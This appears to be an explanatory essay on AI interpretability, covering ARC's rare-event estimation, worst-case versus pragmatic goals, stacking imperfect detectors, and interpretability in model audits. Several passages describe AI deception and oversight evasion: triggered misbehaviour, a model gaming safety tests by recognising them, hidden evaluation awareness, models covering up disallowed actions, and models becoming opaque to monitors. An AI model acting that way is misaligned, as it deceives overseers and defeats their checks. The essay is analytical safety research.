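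The advantage shrinks with depth. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Greater width would restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether mechanistic methods can match sampling as depth grows without limit. ARC's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, adds that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in clock time, because the team didn't seriously try to optimise them for real hardware.

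ARC has similar results for some mathematical problems with random components. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers several such problems, including estimating the probability that every output neuron of a one-layer network is active at once. Its methods roughly match sampling on most of these problems, but do worse on the permanent of a matrix, a quantity related to the determinant.

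### Trained networks

The method for random networks would not work well on a trained one, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the algorithm would discard them. ARC wants to give the algorithm "advice" that identifies which cumulants to keep, and to update that advice at every training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by an ARC researcher, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

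Getting this kind of advice may require watching the network train. The overview notes that most cryptographers think one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it. If a network's weights could hide its structure in the same way, analysing the finished network would fail, and an outside auditor with only the final weights might be unable to use ARC's method.

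Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (2026) is ARC's collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC treats a mechanistic estimate of a model's accuracy as an explanation of its performance. ARC's researchers discuss three recurrent networks in detail, and they fully understand the smallest but not the largest. Christiano later wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

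ARC's contest for better algorithms also uses random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard" on the contest page. One entry from August, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), used networks of width 1,024 and depth 16. It combined an estimate that propagates averages and covariances (weighted three quarters) with a sampled estimate (weighted one quarter), and scored about 25 per cent better than the baseline. This is useful progress on depth, but the method still relies partly on sampling.

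For trained language models, the more practical methods still sample, but more efficiently. Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then correct the estimate for that change, as in importance sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast from a small set of prompts how risks will grow at deployment scale. Both methods assess whole answers instead of single tokens, but neither explains why the model gives those answers.

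### Whether the estimates would mean anything

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, criticises its plans in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The third post, *Low probability estimation*, argues that a perfect analysis of the weights would still leave out facts about the world. A model might behave catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 test prompts and the three are independent, they occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and the weights may not reveal that correlation because it comes from what people write.

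ARC answered that an estimate need only be as good as what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but doubts that such estimates would have much practical use, since a model probably has no information about how often people will trigger its odd misbehaviour. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi also couldn't work out exactly what "knows" means here. For ordinary models this seems the most serious objection, because it would remain even if ARC solved the problem of trained networks.

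*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that the criticisms came before much of the current agenda, and it gives a better answer. Researchers may learn about the inputs by sampling, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. The model needs this stricter treatment because training has optimised it to look good to people, whereas nobody has optimised the world's data to deceive them. In a simple case, researchers could use real inputs to estimate the mean of a Gaussian distribution, then calculate the model's average output over that distribution. This should be more accurate than running the same inputs through the model and averaging the outputs. But it works only if the researchers have chosen a suitable family of distributions, and a poor choice would do the most damage when estimating rare combinations of properties. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

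The estimates could also serve as a training signal, even if nobody trusted them as probabilities. One system would search for input distributions on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, and training would then lower that estimate. Matolcsi thinks this is promising with simpler tools but doubts the ambitious version. Constructing realistic distributions is hard, and training against an unreliable estimate could lower the estimate without lowering the risk. A deceptive model might also behave badly only on a signal that no distribution would plausibly contain, such as the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Deceptive models fall outside the non-adversarial setting, but the first two problems arise with ordinary models too.

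So far, mechanistic training has been shown to work only in a small demonstration. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

Matolcsi objects that a search for explanations with a limited budget must decide which parts of a model to explain in the most detail, and nobody knows how to do this. Christiano replied in 2026 that explaining purely computational systems is now a separate problem, so ARC could no longer blame a failure there on unknown facts about the world. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at less than 50 per cent. Christiano also gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious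 goals before AI overtakes its researchers, and expects that a failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

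## Whether interpretability should be held to the worst case

Interpretability researchers broadly agree that no current tool can guarantee that a large model contains nothing dangerous. They disagree about whether to keep aiming for something close to such a guarantee, as ARC does for rare events, or to treat interpretability as one imperfect check among several.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

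People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as intended, often assume that things will go as badly as possible. They have several reasons, which don't all support the same standard.

One reason to hold interpretability to the worst case is that a model may be working against the people inspecting it. If ten people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI may look for a trap that all ten will miss. Even if most of the plans it could propose are harmless, that offers no protection, because the AI doesn't choose among them at random. This reason doesn't apply to an ordinary model that hides nothing.

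Cryptographers design codes for the worst case, in which someone intercepts every message, because a code that is secure then will also be secure in easier conditions. But a worst-case problem may have no solution. No learning method can predict well on every conceivable dataset, for instance, so researchers have to choose which part of a problem to treat as worst-case and make ordinary assumptions about the rest.

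Many unlikely failures can also add up to a likely one. If a system can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. A tool that works well on average could miss all 100, because each is rare. This risk applies fully to ordinary models, but reducing it doesn't require a perfect tool. Finding and fixing 90 of the 100 ways to fail would lower the chance of a failure to about 10 per cent.

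Some researchers expect misaligned models because they think most of the models that do well in training would be misaligned. This is a claim about frequencies, so it calls for a good estimate of the probability rather than a guarantee. If half of those models were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%.

### The case for aiming high

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a deceptive model can't be relied on to reveal itself in conversation, any more than a terrorist can if asked. He hopes interpretability will become like a brain scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei strongly expected interpretability to reliably diagnose even very advanced models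 within five to ten years.

The goal of finding most problems with a scan falls short of a worst-case guarantee, because the scan can still miss one that matters. But some of the uses Amodei describes would need such a guarantee. Blocking all jailbreaks would need one, since attackers will use whichever jailbreak the scan missed. So would setting bounds on a model's possible errors, so that banks could use it in high-stakes decisions.

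In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a program as it runs. Programmers without one print out a few values at a time and can easily misunderstand what the program is doing. With a debugger, they may suddenly notice several assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also expects understanding to carry over to future models better than a fix that works for unknown reasons.

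Gao proposes to measure progress with strict tests, such as replacing a feature's real activations with the ones its description predicts and checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests the field has devised. Gao sees this as room for improvement, but it also shows that the goal is still far away.

Researchers have made progress on weaker tests. Gao's team trained new models specifically to be easy to interpret, and found that they contained circuits of about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification. The published circuit for that task has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter ablation test, which replaced everything outside them with averages over all the training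 text instead of the task's own prompts. Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models, but admits that fully understanding networks might be impossible.

One critic replied to Gao that meeting a worst-case standard is impossible, because a model contains too much detail for any person to keep in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, since a certain answer requires showing that nothing else in the model would change it. The critic had hoped that people could at least give much more robust answers without a proof, but has become less optimistic. Experiments on single components can mislead, because some components take over when a researcher removes others, and some work against the model's own answer.

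Another reader asked whether different explanations might hold for different regions of the data. That could still provide a worst-case guarantee if someone proved each explanation for its region and the regions together covered every input in the stated set. The certified circuits for image classifiers cover regions of this kind, but far too few to make up a realistic set of inputs.

### Nanda's reasons for doubt

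Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 Nanda argued that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests would provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems. As a rough definition, Nanda suggested that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

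Interpretability tools miss features because a model can spread a feature across many neurons, and because sparse autoencoders and transcoders make errors. According to Amodei's essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, it had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they have to rely on proxies such as reconstruction error, which can be misleading. For example, the natural language autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the one trained on ordinary summaries.

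Nanda's next reason is the long tail. Models seem to contain some clean mechanisms and a huge mess of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but isn't sure. The guess is less reassuring about accidental defects, because a bad habit learned from a few faulty training examples seems more likely to be part of the mess.

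It is also very hard to prove that a model is not misaligned. A researcher who finds a suspicious mechanism can test it with further experiments, but one who finds nothing may have missed something. Nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. Nanda is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than about using it to rule misalignment out, as the fourth rung of Hubinger's ladder requires.

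Nanda says that finding nothing tells us little, but how little depends on the tool's detection rate. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a certain defect, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool would find the defect 60 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4.3\%.$$

With a detection rate of 99 per cent, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Even the first result would be useful if the detection rate were known. But researchers usually measure detection rates on defects they planted themselves, and real defects may be harder to find.

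Scale adds to these problems. Most of the best results are on toy models or older language models, and studying larger ones will probably require language models to do much of the work, which introduces more errors. Nanda's last reason is that a capable model might learn to make its internal computations opaque to the tools, and it is the only one of the six that depends on a model evading examination.

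The failures of current tools on ordinary models support Nanda's reasons well, but they are weaker evidence about future tools. Nanda calls this part of the argument a forecast, isn't very confident in it, and makes an exception for a world where many AI systems do the research.

### Whether 99.9 per cent would be enough

One reply to Nanda is that researchers wouldn't need to prove a negative if they understood 99.9 per cent of a model. They could build a new model from the parts they understood and run that instead, leaving out any deceptive circuit in the remaining 0.1 per cent.

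Running only the rebuilt model avoids the need to search the remainder, but it gives users a different model. Suppose "99.9 per cent" means that the rebuilt model chooses the same next token as the original 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A 1,000-token answer then has a 63 per cent chance of differing in at least one token. Many differences would be harmless, but the missing part might include something useful, such as the ability to recognise an unusual dangerous request. The rebuilt model would need its own safety tests.

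A more basic objection is that nobody is close to 99.9 per cent. One sceptic in the discussion agreed with the idea in principle but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it described.

Another participant questioned what it means to understand a part. A sparse autoencoder might reproduce an activation almost perfectly while passing on information missing from its feature labels, for instance in the exact strengths of the features. A model built from these features could then still include the deceptive circuit. A stricter definition of understanding might fix this, but thousands of heuristics that make sense individually could still combine in unexpected ways. So the proposal works only if the 99.9 per cent refers to parts whose behaviour people can predict, not to the share of activations or performance they can reproduce.

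### Combining imperfect detectors

Nanda still considers interpretability worth investing in, because a flawed detector can help if it misses different things from the others. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of a model's bad actions, and an alarm from either is enough to stop an action. Together they miss $0.1 \times 0.1$, or 1 per cent, if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they both miss the same actions.

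Detectors may also share a blind spot. Suppose 5 per cent of bad actions happen in situations where every detector fails, and the misses are independent elsewhere. Each detector then misses about 5.3 per cent of the other actions, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10 per cent. The two together miss $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^2$, or about 5.3 per cent of all bad actions.

| Number of detectors | Missed if independent | Missed with a shared 5% blind spot | Missed if all misses coincide |
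|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

Three independent detectors would together catch 99.9 per cent of bad actions, but if all detectors share a blind spot covering 5 per cent of those actions, even a hundred of them would catch no more than 95 per cent. To confirm the 99.9 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to run the detectors on about 3,000 known bad actions without a miss. They would probably have to invent most of these, and if the invented cases leave out the blind spot, the detectors will look independent in the test even though they aren't in real use.

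Interpretability tools and behavioural tests may miss different things. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect what the model leaves unwritten, but a probe on the activations might. Both could still fail in situations the developers didn't anticipate, especially if the developers used the same examples to build both.

The benefit also depends on how the detectors are connected. Nanda suggests running a probe that needs little compute on everything, and a test that needs more compute only when the probe raises an alarm. Both detectors then have to catch an action for it to be flagged. If each independently misses 10 per cent, the pair misses $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 per cent, which is worse than either alone. But the false alarm rate falls from 1 per cent for each detector to 0.01 per cent for the pair if the false alarms are independent.

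### What developers use interpretability for now

Nanda also suggested using interpretability to make a model think that it isn't being tested. Anthropic did something similar when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

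The researchers only had to change the model's behaviour enough to show that the 0 per cent figure was misleading, which didn't require a complete explanation of the model. But the subtraction removed only part of the problem, so 8 per cent isn't an upper limit on the misalignment the tests could have found. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites the audit as a case where a simple method worked better than complex ones.

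Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders' descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They then checked these cases with independent methods. They also tested the autoencoders on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with the autoencoders were better at finding what was wrong with the model than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded without access to its training data.

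Interpretability helped researchers find problems in these audits, but showing that a model has no serious problem is much harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Those claims are worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. As with detectors, this works well only if the four lines of evidence wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists one possible shared weakness as a limitation: models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

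Anthropic argues that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. This is an average-case claim, so it allows for a terrible but improbable worst case. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check the test results behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions after hearing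 Anthropic's feedback.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to Nanda's position. For years, its main aim was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only text will miss more as this continues, so Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to develop monitors that read activations.

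The team also investigates incidents, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Because investigators already know what the model did, they don't have to search the whole model for an unknown defect. They want to know what the model was "thinking" or which details of the situation led to the action, and they can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the model again.

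Outside safety, people can often check the benefits of interpretability without trusting the explanation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a reply to critics of the field, mentions that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. They could measure the classifier's accuracy directly, so it didn't matter whether every attribution was faithful.

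### Where the sides differ

The two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. Amodei wants a high probability of finding problems but says partial progress helps too. Gao's critic likes most of the ambitious research projects and thinks many of them are more likely than other methods to work on very different future models. The critic mainly objects to choosing a probably impossible goal.

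Researchers disagree over whether partial methods can keep improving safety as developers rely on them more. One defender of ambitious research argues that the improvement will level off, because using a detector to train or select models favours those it fails to flag. This can happen even if no model is trying to evade detection. Suppose 90 of 100 trained models are defective, and a probe misses 10 per cent of the defective ones but never flags a good one. The probe passes nine defective models and ten good ones, so 47 per cent of those that pass are defective. Full understanding might let developers correct the cause of the defect, and the defender thinks it may also be harder for models to evade. No one has yet achieved that understanding for a large model, so these advantages remain hypothetical.

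They also disagree about how much time there is. In 2025, Amodei thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, several years before he expected reliable diagnosis. That timeline favours tools developers can use now. The defender of ambitious research judges it by what it might achieve with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of help from AI, so work that looks very limited today can still seem promising.

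Some critics think pragmatic researchers aim too low. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complains that much of AI safety research looks for marginal improvements and doesn't even aspire to solve misalignment, but says this isn't mainly aimed at Nanda's team. Others reply that methods such as monitoring and control could prevent a catastrophe even if they aren't a general solution. How reliable a tool needs to be depends partly on what developers do when it finds nothing. If they take that as permission to release a model, they need to know how often the tool misses a serious defect. If they would have released the model anyway, even a tool that finds half of the defects is an improvement.
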